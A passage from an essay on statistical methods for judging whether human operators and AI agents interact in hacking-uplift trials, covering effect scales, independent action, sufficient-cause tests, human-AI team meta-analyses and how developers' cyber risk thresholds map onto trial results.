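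*Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) examined 64,929 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews in health care. In about 10% of them, heterogeneity was significant for risk differences but not for a ratio measure. The reverse happened in about 1%.

The pattern is consistent, but it may be due more to the tests than to the treatments. Shrier, Poole and Vanderweele, in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, argue that the tests may differ in statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists. This is easiest to see when a treatment works in one place and does nothing in another, because the effect then varies on every scale, arguably to the same degree. In the two invented cases below, an agent works on only one of two systems, with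 100 attempts in each arm. The last two columns show how many standard errors separate the two systems' effects. Values above 1.96 are significant at the usual 5% level.

| System where the agent has no effect | System where it works | Risk differences | Log odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% with or without it | 30% rises to 50% | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 30% with or without it | 5% rises to 20% | 1.9 | 2.6 |

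In the top row, only the risk differences vary significantly, and in the bottom row, only the odds ratios do. UNC's *Lesson9 Non uniform treatment effects* (2022), a set of lecture slides, also notes that either test can be more powerful, depending on the scenario. A survey that counts significant results would therefore favour whichever scale had the less powerful test in the studies it included.

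Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing the amount of heterogeneity as well as its significance. Their main measure, I², estimates the share of the variation between studies that is not due to chance. It was also higher for risk differences, but it is based on the same statistic as the test, and it rises with sample size even if the true spread between studies stays the same. A second measure, the spread divided by the average effect, does not have that fault and was higher for risk differences too, although it becomes erratic when the average effect is near zero. Zhao and colleagues present their results as supporting evidence, not proof, which seems right. The surveys make it somewhat more likely that ratios are steadier than risk differences in medicine, but they don't show whether the same is true of hacking.

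### What would keep an odds ratio constant?

Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2018) accepted the point about power but were surprised that those who made it left out the theoretical reason to expect odds ratios to vary less, which is that a rate cannot exceed 100%. If one group goes from 27% to 46%, a group that starts above 81% cannot gain the same 19 points.

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales*, calculated how often equal effects are possible on each scale. If three of the four success rates are drawn at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, a fourth rate that makes the effects equal always exists for odds ratios, but only three-quarters of the time for risk ratios and two-thirds of the time for risk differences. They add that real success rates need not be spread evenly, so the calculation does not show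 which measure is steadier in practice.

Odds ratios can take any value at any baseline rate, and risk differences cannot. Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, doubts that this shows anything about the world, because the baseline rate is only one way to describe a group. Another is the odds product, which is the odds of success with treatment multiplied by the odds without it. The odds product puts no limit on the risk difference, so someone who described groups that way would see no reason to expect risk differences to vary. In *Rejoinder to discussions on "Instrumental variable estimation of the causal hazard ratio"*, Wang, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2022) respond to a similar argument by writing that there is "no reason to believe that nature also prefers the baseline risk".

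This reply is only partly convincing for hacking trials. On the easier target discussed earlier, the ceiling on success rates makes a constant risk difference impossible, however anyone describes the target. But that is no evidence that another measure is constant across all targets.

Expecting a constant odds ratio across targets calls for a mechanism, but Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2018), in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, know of no generally applicable biological mechanism that would keep the odds ratio, the risk ratio or the risk difference constant between populations. They also point out that a constant odds ratio can require an intervention to rescue a larger share of failures where baseline success is higher. Suppose an agent multiplies the odds of success by 6 on every target and never spoils an attempt that would have worked without it. It must then rescue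 20% of failures on a target where 5% of attempts succeed without it, and 71% on a target where half do. A defender of the skill-minus-difficulty model can explain this increase by saying that failures on an easier target are more often near misses, but that explanation comes from the model, not the trial.

A constant odds ratio also implies that the agent will achieve nothing where the baseline is exactly zero. The model avoids this by assuming that every attempt has some chance of success. That may be hard to believe when an unskilled person is relying on a scanner whose list of known flaws is useless against the target system.

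Colnet and colleagues show that for any measure, one can construct a process under which that measure captures the effect of treatment. For the odds ratio, one such process is that success depends on skill minus difficulty, plus luck that follows a logistic distribution. Supporters of the odds ratio can therefore propose a mechanism, but they haven't shown that break-ins follow it. Other processes favour other measures. In stroke data that Colnet and colleagues discuss, drugs for high blood pressure multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 both in patients with an untreated risk of 1.5% and in those with an untreated risk of 20%. The odds ratios were 0.60 and 0.55, and the drugs prevented 0.6 strokes per 100 patients in the first group and 8 in the second.

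### Why the risk ratio has a weaker claim

The stroke data might suggest using risk ratios instead, and the surveys of meta-analyses give no reason to prefer odds ratios. Sterne and Egger found the two measures about equally heterogeneous, as did Zhao and colleagues. The choice hardly matters when success is rare. On the hard target in the table of three targets, for example, the help has a risk ratio of 7.1 and an odds ratio of 7.4.

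Odds ratios and risk ratios diverge as success becomes common, because a risk ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the baseline rate. As Wang notes, a baseline of 50% limits it to 2, and a baseline of 80% limits it to 1.25. In the running example, this ceiling guaranteed a negative risk-ratio interaction however well the team performed. A constant risk ratio is therefore plausible only when even the stronger arms succeed fairly rarely, which is unlikely in a trial with a capable agent.

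Risk ratios, unlike odds ratios, also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. However, odds ratios shift when researchers pool targets of different difficulty. Analysts can deal with this by including difficulty in the model, as item response theory does, but they cannot remove the ceiling on a risk ratio.

### Does a logistic model need a product term?

If the skill-minus-difficulty model is right and the operator's and agent's skills are additive, a logistic regression needs no product term for the two. The agent will still raise the success rate by more percentage points for some operators than for others. Social scientists have argued for two decades over whether to call that difference an interaction.

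In *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* (2003), the economists Chunrong Ai and Edward Norton criticised colleagues for reading the product term's coefficient as the interaction. They argued that if the question is about probabilities, the interaction is how much one factor changes the other's effect on the probability. This interaction can be positive when the coefficient is zero or negative, and its sign can differ between people when the model includes other variables. In the running example, the coefficient is −0.31 and the interaction in probabilities is +15 points, so testing the coefficient for significance does not test the interaction in probabilities.

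William Berry, Jacqueline DeMeritt and Justin Esarey (2010) took this further in political science, where researchers usually required a significant product term before claiming an interaction. In *Testing for Interaction in Binary Logit and Probit Models*, they argued that such a term is neither necessary nor sufficient for two variables to interact in influencing a probability. They call one source of interaction *compression*, the flattening of the logistic curve near 0% and 100%. For example, a reminder to vote may do little for people almost certain to vote and a lot for undecided people. They consider this a real difference in the reminder's effect, which researchers shouldn't dismiss as an artefact if their theory is about the probability of voting. If the theory is about an underlying, unbounded inclination to vote, the product term is the right thing to test.

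Carlisle Rainey (2016) replied in *Compression and Conditional Effects* that researchers should include the product term even when they expect compression alone, because without it the shape of the curve produces an estimated interaction whether or not one exists. In the running example, suppose the team had succeeded in 45% of attempts, so that the risk differences added up exactly, and the four arms were of equal size. A logistic regression without a product term would estimate success rates of 7.8%, 17.2%, 27.2% and 47.8%, which imply an additive interaction of +11 points. With the product term, the model reproduces the actual rates, and the additive interaction is zero.

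Rainey's argument is about estimation, and it is compatible with Ai and Norton's view of what to estimate. An analyst can include the product term and then report whichever quantity fits the question. A developer deciding whom to refuse needs the difference in percentage points, while someone studying whether operators and agents combine their skills well needs the product term's coefficient, provided that log-odds measure skill.

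## The case for starting from how attacks succeed

The arguments for additive and odds-ratio interaction both start from a scale, and "no synergy" then means no interaction on that scale. Another approach starts from how the attack works. It describes what the operator and agent would do if they didn't help each other, calculates how often they would compromise the target, and compares the team's success rate with that. Anyone who objects to the result has to dispute that description.

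### Attacking from separate rooms

Suppose the operator and the agent attack the same system from separate rooms. Neither learns from the other or gets in the other's way, and the attempt succeeds if either breaks in. If one's success also tells us nothing about the other's, this is *independent action*. The system survives only if both fail, so the failure rates multiply:

(1 − p10) × (1 − p01) = 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56

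The pair therefore succeeds in 44% of attempts. *Developing combination strategies using PD-1 checkpoint inhibitors to treat cancer* illustrates the same calculation for two drugs with a box that represents all the patients. A horizontal band shows those who respond to one drug, and a vertical band shows those who respond to the other. Here the bands cover 20% and 30% of attempts and overlap on 6%, so together they cover 44%.

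That formula assumes that nothing would break in without the operator or the agent. In the running example the scanner gets in 5% of the time, and both the 20% and the 30% include its successes. We can treat the scanner as a separate attacker, and write a for the chance that the operator's skill adds and b for the chance that the agent adds:

1 − p10 = (1 − p00)(1 − a)

1 − p01 = (1 − p00)(1 − b)

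1 − p11 = (1 − p00)(1 − a)(1 − b)

This makes a 15.8% and b 26.3%. Substituting the first two lines into the last gives

1 − p11 = (1 − p10)(1 − p01) / (1 − p00) = 0.56 / 0.95 = 0.589

so independent action predicts 41.1% for the team. The shorter formula gave 44% because it counted the scanner twice. We have met 41.1% before, as the neutral point for ratios of failure rates. An analyst who compares those ratios is testing for independent action, knowingly or not.

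Since failure rates multiply, their logarithms add. The negative logarithm of the failure rate is 0.05 in the reference arm, 0.22 for the operator, 0.36 for the agent and 0.92 for the team, so the interaction on this scale is 0.92 − 0.22 − 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.39, which is positive. Cancer researchers use the same scale when they count "log kills". In an example from *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing*, two drugs each kill 99% of tumour cells, and the survivors overlap only by chance. Then 1% of 1% survive both, and two log kills plus two make four. (This is also why allowing ten attempts reversed the other measures but not the one for failure.)

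The idea comes from testing poisons. Bliss (1939) distinguished three cases: the poisons act independently, one poison can substitute for another, or the mixture has a larger or smaller effect than expected from its ingredients. Pearce and Greenland trace later epidemiological versions, including one by Clarice Weinberg, to this literature. According to *Combination Cancer Therapy and Reference Models for Assessing Drug Synergy in Glioblastoma*, Bliss's model is still among the most popular for drug combinations.

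Independent action and addition give nearly the same prediction when success is rare, so the choice between them matters only when attackers often get in. *Interaction as Departure from Additivity in Case-Control Studies* describes the same near-agreement for rare diseases. On the better-defended system, where the first three arms succeeded at 1%, 4% and 6%, independent action predicts 8.85% for the team and addition predicts 9%.

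### A route that opens only for the pair

Fernandez-de-Cossio, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues (2017), in *Missing and spurious interaction in additive, multiplicative and odds ratio models*, turn this model against the usual scales. They add one more route to the outcome, which works only when both factors are present, and define interaction as that route ever working. In the running example, the joint route would have to work in 32% of attempts to lift the team from 41.1% to 60%. Other strengths of the joint route give other verdicts:

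| How often the joint route works | Team's success rate | Additive interaction | Odds-ratio interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 41.1% | −4 points | 0.34 |
| 7% | 45% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 32% | 60% | +15 points | 0.74 |
| 44% | 67.1% | +22 points | 1 |

A pair with no joint route looks antagonistic on both scales, and strongly so in odds ratios. For the pair to look neutral in odds ratios, its joint route has to work 44% of the time. Fernandez-de-Cossio and colleagues call the usual scales biased, which is fair if break-ins do happen by separate routes. Someone who thinks success depends on total skill minus difficulty could just as fairly call independent action biased. Their disagreement would then be about how break-ins happen, which researchers can investigate.

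Under independent action, extra effort can also count as synergy. *Analysis of drug combinations* describes two drugs with identical dose curves. Four units of either produce the effect 25% of the time, and eight units produce it 91% of the time. Independent action predicts 44% for four units of each, so a mixture that worked 60% of the time would count as synergy, even though eight units of either drug alone would do far better. The same may be true of operators if they spend the early hours learning the target and succeed mostly in the later ones. A team that uses four hours of a person's time and four of an agent's should then be compared with eight hours of either alone.

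Loewe additivity, the main rival to Bliss's model in pharmacology, handles this by comparing doses instead of effects. The method, as described by Vakil and Trappe (2019) in *Drug Combinations*, divides the amount of each drug in the mixture by the amount that would produce the same effect alone, then adds the two fractions. Suppose an operator alone needs 10 hours to reach a 60% success rate, an agent alone needs 20, and a team needs 4 hours of the operator's time and 8 of the agent's. Then 4/10 + 8/20 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the team needed less effort than expected. This comparison makes sense for hacking, but it requires trials with several time limits, and a four-arm trial has only one.

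### Targets that are hard for everyone

The weakest part of independent action is independence. A well-defended system is hard for operators and agents alike, so their successes will tend to fall on the same targets. In Bliss's general formula, which Vakil and Trappe reproduce, a number r describes how closely the two susceptibilities go together:

combined rate = better rate + weaker rate × (1 − better rate) × (1 − r)

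If there is no scanner, and the agent alone breaches 30% of targets and the operator alone breaches 20%, the combined rate is 44% when r = 0. When r = 1, the agent would also breach every target the operator breaches, so the combined rate is 30%.

The mix of targets alone can change the answer substantially. In each row below, the operator's success rate averages 20% and the agent's 30%, there is no scanner, and the two succeed or fail independently on any given target.

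| Targets | Operator's success rates | Agent's success rates | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 20% | 30% | 44% |
| Half easy, half impossible | 40% and 0% | 60% and 0% | 38% |
| Half suit the operator, half the agent | 40% and 0% | 0% and 60% | 50% |

In the middle row, at least one succeeds on 1 − 0.60 × 0.40 = 76% of the easy targets and none of the impossible ones, which gives 38% overall. If a real team succeeded on 40% of these targets, an analyst working from the averages would compare that with a predicted 44% and report antagonism. An analyst who had separated easy targets from impossible ones would compare it with a predicted 38% and report synergy. Adding a scanner that gets into 10% of the easy targets changes the two predictions to 41.1% and 36.7%, so the analysts would still disagree about a team that succeeded on 40%.

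Researchers can fix this by calculating the prediction for each target and then averaging the results. They can also do without the formula by pairing each operator's solo attempt with an agent's solo attempt on the same target and counting the pairs in which at least one got in. If both have the scanner, each pair gets two tries with it, so the count is slightly high. Either method needs several attempts per target. Sorting targets into "easy" and "hard" only partly helps, because targets within each group still vary.

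Independent action can't explain a large enough team result, whatever the mix of targets. As long as neither partner ever makes things worse, independent action on a single target never predicts more than the sum of the separate effects, and the same limit holds for averages across targets. In the running example, independent action could therefore produce at most the additive prediction of 45%. A team success rate of 43% might come from specialists who suit different targets, but a rate of 60% could not.

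### Attempts that need both partners

Rothman's 1976 *sufficient-cause* model expresses the same point more directly. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome. *Unraveling Causality* describes the model as an answer to "why does it happen?", whereas the more familiar counterfactual model answers "what if?". One sufficient cause of a break-in might include a skilled operator, a forgotten account and a quiet weekend. Another might include an agent and no operator, and a third might include both an operator and an agent. In this model, synergy means that at least one sufficient cause needs both.

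We can't observe the same attempt under all four conditions, but the success rates let us calculate the minimum share of attempts that needed both the operator and the agent. The operator alone succeeds in 20% of attempts, the agent alone in 30%, and the team in 60%. Team successes that the operator would also have achieved alone therefore make up at most 20% of attempts, and those that the agent would have achieved alone make up at most 30%. That leaves at least 60 − 20 − 30 = 10% of attempts that must have needed both.

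Tyler VanderWeele and James Robins proved this result in 2007 and 2008, and VanderWeele and Knol give it alongside two variants:

| Quantity | Running example | What a value above zero proves |
|---|---|---|
| p11 − p10 − p01 | 10% | Some attempts succeed with both partners and fail with either alone |
| p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 | 15% | The same, if neither partner ever spoils an attempt |
| p11 − p10 − p01 − p00 | 5% | Some attempts succeed with both partners and fail in all three other arms |

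The middle row is additive interaction. If neither partner ever does harm, the 5% of attempts that succeed with the scanner would also have succeeded with the operator alone and with the agent alone. Subtracting 20% and 30% removes that 5% twice, so we can add it back once, and the minimum share of attempts that needed both partners rises to 15%. The first analyst's 15 points matter more for this reason than for the shape of any curve, because under the no-harm assumption they give a lower limit on how many attempts depended on the pair.

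The assumption is strong, though, and data cannot confirm it, because it concerns every attempt, not the average. VanderWeele and Knol find it plausible that smoking never prevents lung cancer in anyone, but not that alcohol never prevents a stroke. I think hacking is more like the alcohol case. An operator may overrule a sound plan or follow bad advice from the agent, as people did in Riedl and Weidmann's second dataset, and a careless agent may alert the defenders. The stricter test in the top row is therefore safer for a hacking trial.

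Dividing all three quantities by p00 turns them into thresholds for RERI, the relative excess risk due to interaction. RERI must exceed 1 for the top row, 0 for the middle row and 2 for the bottom row. It is 3 in the running example, which exceeds all three. It also exceeds them in a study cited by VanderWeele and Knol, where the risk ratio for diarrhoeal disease was 2.63 with rotavirus, 1.13 with the parasite *Giardia* and 10.72 with both. RERI was 7.96, with a 95% interval from 3.13 to 18.92. If the study dealt with confounding, some people with both infections evidently fell ill who would have stayed well with either one alone.

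Sampling error makes the strict test hard to pass. With 200 attempts per arm, the estimate of 10 points has a 95% interval from about −1 to +21, whereas the interval for additive interaction excluded zero by a wide margin. At the same success rates, the strict test would need about 235 attempts per arm for its interval to exclude zero. The tests are also safest when researchers randomise skill as well as the agent.

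Failing the test does not settle whether any success needed both partners. Pearce and Greenland illustrate this with two people, but the example works equally well with two target systems. One system falls to the operator alone, to the agent alone or to both together, and the other falls only to both together. The success rates are 0% with neither partner, 50% with either alone and 100% with the team. Additive interaction is therefore zero, although one of the team's two successes needed both partners, because that system is offset by the one that either partner could have taken alone. The four rates would be the same if one system fell whenever the operator was present and the other whenever the agent was, but then no success would need both partners.

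Going further requires assumptions, because the model has more unknowns than a trial has results. *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* counts nine classes of sufficient cause for two factors, but there are only four observed rates. One extra assumption is "no redundancy", which rules out two of the unknown components occurring at almost the same time. *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* explains that, under this and some other conditions, a departure from multiplied failure rates becomes a test for sufficient causes that need both factors. The bar in the running example would drop from 50% to 41.1%. That seems too low for a hacking trial with varied targets, since the operator and agent who suited different targets reached 50% without any attempt that needed both.

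### Dividing the work

An attempt can need both partners even if they don't work closely together or make each other better. Suppose that an intrusion has two stages, and that a partner's chance of completing the second does not depend on who completed the first.

| | First stage | Second stage | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Agent | 37.5% | 80% | 30% |
| Better partner at each stage | 80% | 80% | 64% |

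The team reaches 64%, although neither partner does better at any stage than when working alone. It passes the strict test because 64 − 20 − 30 = 14%, which is above zero. In that 14% of attempts, the operator alone would have got stuck at the second stage and the agent alone at the first.

The team still has to know which partner is better at each stage. If it gave each stage to the worse partner, it would succeed in 37.5% × 25%, or 9.4%, of attempts. If it chose a partner at random for each stage, it would succeed in about 31%, hardly more than the agent alone. The gain comes from giving each stage to the better partner and being able to hand the work over.

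The two-stage attack also shows that "independent" is ambiguous. If the operator and the agent worked separately, at least one would get in 44% of the time, so the team's 64% looks like strong synergy. But suppose that both tried each stage, and that either one's success at the first let both go on to the second. They would pass the first stage in 87.5% of attempts and the second in 85% of those, for 74% overall, and 64% would then look like a shortfall. The two predictions differ over whether sharing a foothold counts as cooperation. I think it should, because an attacker without a partner would lose that benefit, but anyone who uses independent action in a report needs to specify which version they mean.

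### Beating the better partner

Research on human-AI teams mostly uses the simpler best-member comparison, in which the team has to beat whichever member does better alone. Its advantage here is that the two analysts would have to agree, because 60% is more than 30% whichever scale they use. It is also the natural test for someone who can use either partner and is deciding whether to use both.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the main evidence, combining 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI combinations did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations beat the stronger member by 0.46 standard deviations when that was the human, but fell short of it by 0.54 when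 it was the AI.

One of the experiments they describe used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI, and that people who are bad at it don't. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

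Most of these experiments predate capable generative AI, so they are out of date for current agents. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a more recent meta-analysis in which AI agents find, read and code new studies of generative AI. As of October 2026, human-AI combinations still performed worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations across 171 effect sizes (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52), or by 0.20 without outlying experiments. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, as the two-stage example suggests. That finding is exploratory and not corrected for the many comparisons made. In the 2024 analysis, only 3 experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance.

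I doubt the negative averages carry over to hacking. About 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people chose among set options. In those tasks a pair must settle on one answer, and may pass over a good suggestion for a bad one. If errors on the bird images were independent, at least one member of the pair would have been right on 95% of them, but the pair still had to work out which one. In hacking, a successful break-in usually shows who was right, and one partner's failed attempt doesn't cancel the other's success. The 2024 analysis also required results for the human alone and the AI alone, and it left out tasks that one or both could do only with the other's help, which are the cases the sufficient-cause tests are meant to detect.

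For the same reason, a hacking team can pass the best-member comparison too easily. In the running example, a team at 35% would beat the agent's 30% but fall short of the 41.1% predicted for partners who never communicated. Beating the better member is enough to justify using both, but is weak evidence that they cooperate. The comparison is equivalent to Bliss's formula with r = 1, which assumes that the weaker partner never breaks into any target that the stronger one would miss.

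### Different mechanisms, identical tables

Jack Siemiatycki and Duncan Thomas showed in 1981 that even passing a test reveals little about mechanism. VanderWeele and Knol retell their argument with a disease that requires two stages, each with a 1% chance of occurring. One exposure raises the chance of the first stage to 2%, and another raises the chance of the second to 5%. Neither exposure alters what the other does. The disease risks are 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% and 0.05% with one, and 0.10% with both. The risk-ratio interaction is exactly 1, but additive interaction is positive, and the data pass even the strictest test for cases that need both exposures. Such cases do exist, but only because the disease requires both stages.

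VanderWeele and Knol also give an example in which nothing could physically interact. Two genetic variants each stop the body making a different protein, and the disease appears only when both proteins are missing. A target with two defences, either of which would stop an attack, could work the same way. If the operator disables one defence and the agent disables the other, every break-in needs both the operator and the agent, even if neither knows the other exists.

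In 1991, W. D. Thompson proposed rules of thumb for how risks combine when causes do not interact biologically. Risks should multiply if the causes act on different stages of a disease, and add if a single event is enough to bring it on. The rules do not work in reverse because, as VanderWeele and Knol point out, risks that add might come from a single-event disease with no interaction or from a multistage disease in which the causes hinder each other.

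The running example has the same problem. Its four success rates could come from a joint route that works 32% of the time. They could also come from an attack in two stages, with these chances of passing each:

| | First stage | Second stage | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled person with scanner | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Skilled operator | 75% | 26.7% | 20% |
| Agent | 37.5% | 80% | 30% |
| Team, using the better partner at each stage | 75% | 80% | 60% |

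Or the operator might do none of the hacking, and double the agent's success rate by catching its mistakes. The explanation affects which improvement in the agent would make the operator unnecessary: better performance at the first stage if the partners divide the work, or greater reliability if the operator catches mistakes. The success rates are identical under every explanation, so no choice of scale can tell them apart. Records of how far each attempt got and who carried out each step might distinguish them. Under the two-stage explanation, about 75% of the team's attempts should pass the first stage, with the operator doing the work, whereas an operator who only catches mistakes would carry out none of the steps.

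## Which scale risk thresholds call for

Whether a developer releases an agent usually depends on a risk threshold, a level of danger above which the developer has promised to add safeguards or stop work. To make this decision, the developer may not need to know how a team breaks in. Which measure of interaction helps, if any, depends on what quantity the threshold limits.

### What the thresholds count

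Developers write thresholds as an absolute amount of harm or probability, as an increase over a baseline, or as a described capability without a number. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses all three. It defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, but its safeguards depend on two levels of capability. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was coming. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and named Astra as the first model to meet it.

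A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, relates the company's practices to California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI. It describes cyber offence partly in relative terms, such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". But according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk in absolute terms, as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

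Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon also tie deployment to risk thresholds but apply them in substantially different ways, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, propose numerical criteria for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require public reporting of safety evaluations, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, which draws on the same 16 interviews as their earlier account.

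| Threshold | Operative words or rule | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe harm | "thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars" | Absolute harm |
| OpenAI, systemic risk | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Absolute harm |
| OpenAI, High cyber capability | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Described capability |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber capability | Exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | Described capability |
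| OpenAI, High biological capability | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with 2021 tools | Increase over a baseline, no number |
| Gupta and colleagues, material uplift | A gain of at least 10% of the metric's range | Increase over a baseline |
| Gupta and colleagues, reliability | Likelihood of success above a level based on past attacks | Absolute probability |

None of these thresholds mentions interaction, but several imply a particular arm of a trial. The phrase "without human intervention" in the Critical threshold implies the agent-only arm, so a team's success rate is little evidence of whether a model meets that part of the threshold. It is less clear which arm the High threshold implies. The framework describes that threshold in terms of automation, but OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains that it also covers models that "meaningfully assist"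 with complex intrusions. Measuring assistance requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

A threshold that describes a capability also leaves open how often the model must succeed. An agent could be said to be able to break into a hardened system whether it succeeds in 1 of 100 attempts or in 90. Someone has to choose a required success rate before a trial can show whether a model meets the threshold.

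The word "increase" could mean a difference or a ratio. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as able to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, which suggests a ratio. It says Critical capability could introduce new pathways, which have a baseline of zero and therefore no ratio. OpenAI uses a numerical ratio for AI research, where one sign of Critical capability is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, but it gives no such figure for cyberattacks.

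Gupta and colleagues measured uplift as a difference in scores. They had 527 non-experts plan attacks on paper, with or without an unreleased model, and experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had been made with it. To count as material uplift, a gain had to be statistically significant and equal at least 10% of the scoring range, which is 10 percentage points when the score is a likelihood of success. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Plans can look dangerous even when the model has added little to the danger, since experts put the chemical plans' average likelihood of causing mass casualties at 11%, above the separate threshold based on past attacks.

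In the running example, a 10-point rule would flag the agent, which adds 25 points for unskilled operators and 40 for skilled ones. On the better-defended system, where every arm succeeds one-fifth as often, the same agent adds only 5 and 8 points and would not be flagged. The risk ratios are the same on both systems, 6 for unskilled operators and 3 for skilled ones. Anyone who sets a threshold as a difference in success rates therefore has to specify the targets too, or a developer could stay under it by testing on harder ones.

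### What each measure does to expected harm

To connect a success rate with deaths or dollars, we need the other things that determine harm:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × loss per success

Suppose skilled operators make 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs the victims $100,000. If the agent raises the operators' success rate from 20% to 60%, the expected annual loss rises from $20 million to $60 million.

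The risk ratio of 3 carries straight through the formula, because tripling one factor triples the product. The risk difference of 40 points gives 400 extra compromises, or $40 million. The odds ratio of 6 gives neither figure. An analyst who multiplied the original loss by 6 would forecast $120 million, which is more than the $100 million that victims would lose if every attempt succeeded. (The mistake matters little when success is rare in both arms.)

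Likewise, the additive interaction of 15 points corresponds to 150 compromises and $15 million, but an odds-ratio interaction of 0.74 has no fixed value in compromises or dollars until someone converts it back into success rates.

These calculations hold the other factors fixed, but an agent may well change them too. If it also doubles the number of attempts, there will be 1,200 compromises instead of 200. On the multiplicative scale, three times the success rate and twice the attempts produce six times the harm, with no interaction. On the additive scale, the higher success rate alone would have added 400 compromises and the extra attempts alone 200, so the remaining 400 of the 1,000 additional compromises occur only because both changed. The division of credit again depends on the scale, although this time there is no doubt about how the factors combine.

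Expected harm is also an average, so it can't show whether any single incident would cross a threshold. A thousand break-ins costing $2 million each add up to $2 billion, but none reaches $1 billion. For a single-incident threshold, the last factor should be the chance that a successful break-in becomes a catastrophe. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, then 1,000 attempts a year produce an expected 0.002 catastrophes a year at a 20% success rate and 0.006 at 60%. The success rate is still a multiplier, so expected catastrophes rise by the same factor as the risk ratio, which is 3 here.

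### How cyber risk models fill in the numbers

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) make the most fully developed attempt to fill in this formula. They argue that capability thresholds cannot show how much risk a safeguard removes, because nobody has measured the risk, and that expected harm would give regulators something more concrete to agree on. They built nine models of scenarios ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

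Each model starts with a baseline, built from threat reports, case studies and expert review, in which attackers get no significant help from AI. The model divides the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and multiplies the chances of completing each step, given success at the one before. Estimators then judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve security problems up to a certain difficulty. Finally, a computer draws repeatedly from the estimators' ranges to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

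Multiplying steps favours risk ratios for the same reason that multiplying attempts and losses does. Here is one invented way in which an agent could raise a skilled operator's success rate from 20% to 60%:

| | Without agent | With agent | Gain in points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 50% | 75% | 25 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Second step, after the first succeeds | 40% | 80% | 40 | 2 | 6 |
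| Whole attack | 20% | 60% | 40 | 3 | 6 |

The risk ratios for the steps multiply to give the risk ratio for the attack. The odds ratios multiply to 18, three times the attack's true odds ratio, and the percentage-point gains add up to 65 instead of 40. Murray and colleagues switch to the formula for independent action when an attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work, so the right rule depends on how the steps combine, even within one model.

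They measure the improvement in attackers' success as a risk ratio, which they call "efficacy uplift". They divide credit among the factors by taking logarithms, so each factor's share depends on how many times larger it has become. In the example with twice the attempts and three times the success rate, this method would give 39% of the credit to attempts and 61% to the success rate. It would give none to the combination, but only because a product has no interaction on the log scale, so the calculation cannot show whether the two factors reinforce each other.

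The numbers are uncertain. Nine human experts estimated the factors for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the full set, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model to play five different experts, and one human checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

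Hacking trials measure only the success rate in the formula, so better trials would mostly improve the factor that experts already disagree about least. In the models, AI available in late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, but it did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the figures are based on AI systems that are now out of date. The models' structure is more useful than their estimates because it shows where a trial result would enter the calculation.

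### A limit of 500 compromises

Suppose a developer has promised to restrict its agent if skilled operators using it would compromise systems at least 500 times in 1,000 attempts, and that the trial's test system resembles the real targets. The running example then gives:

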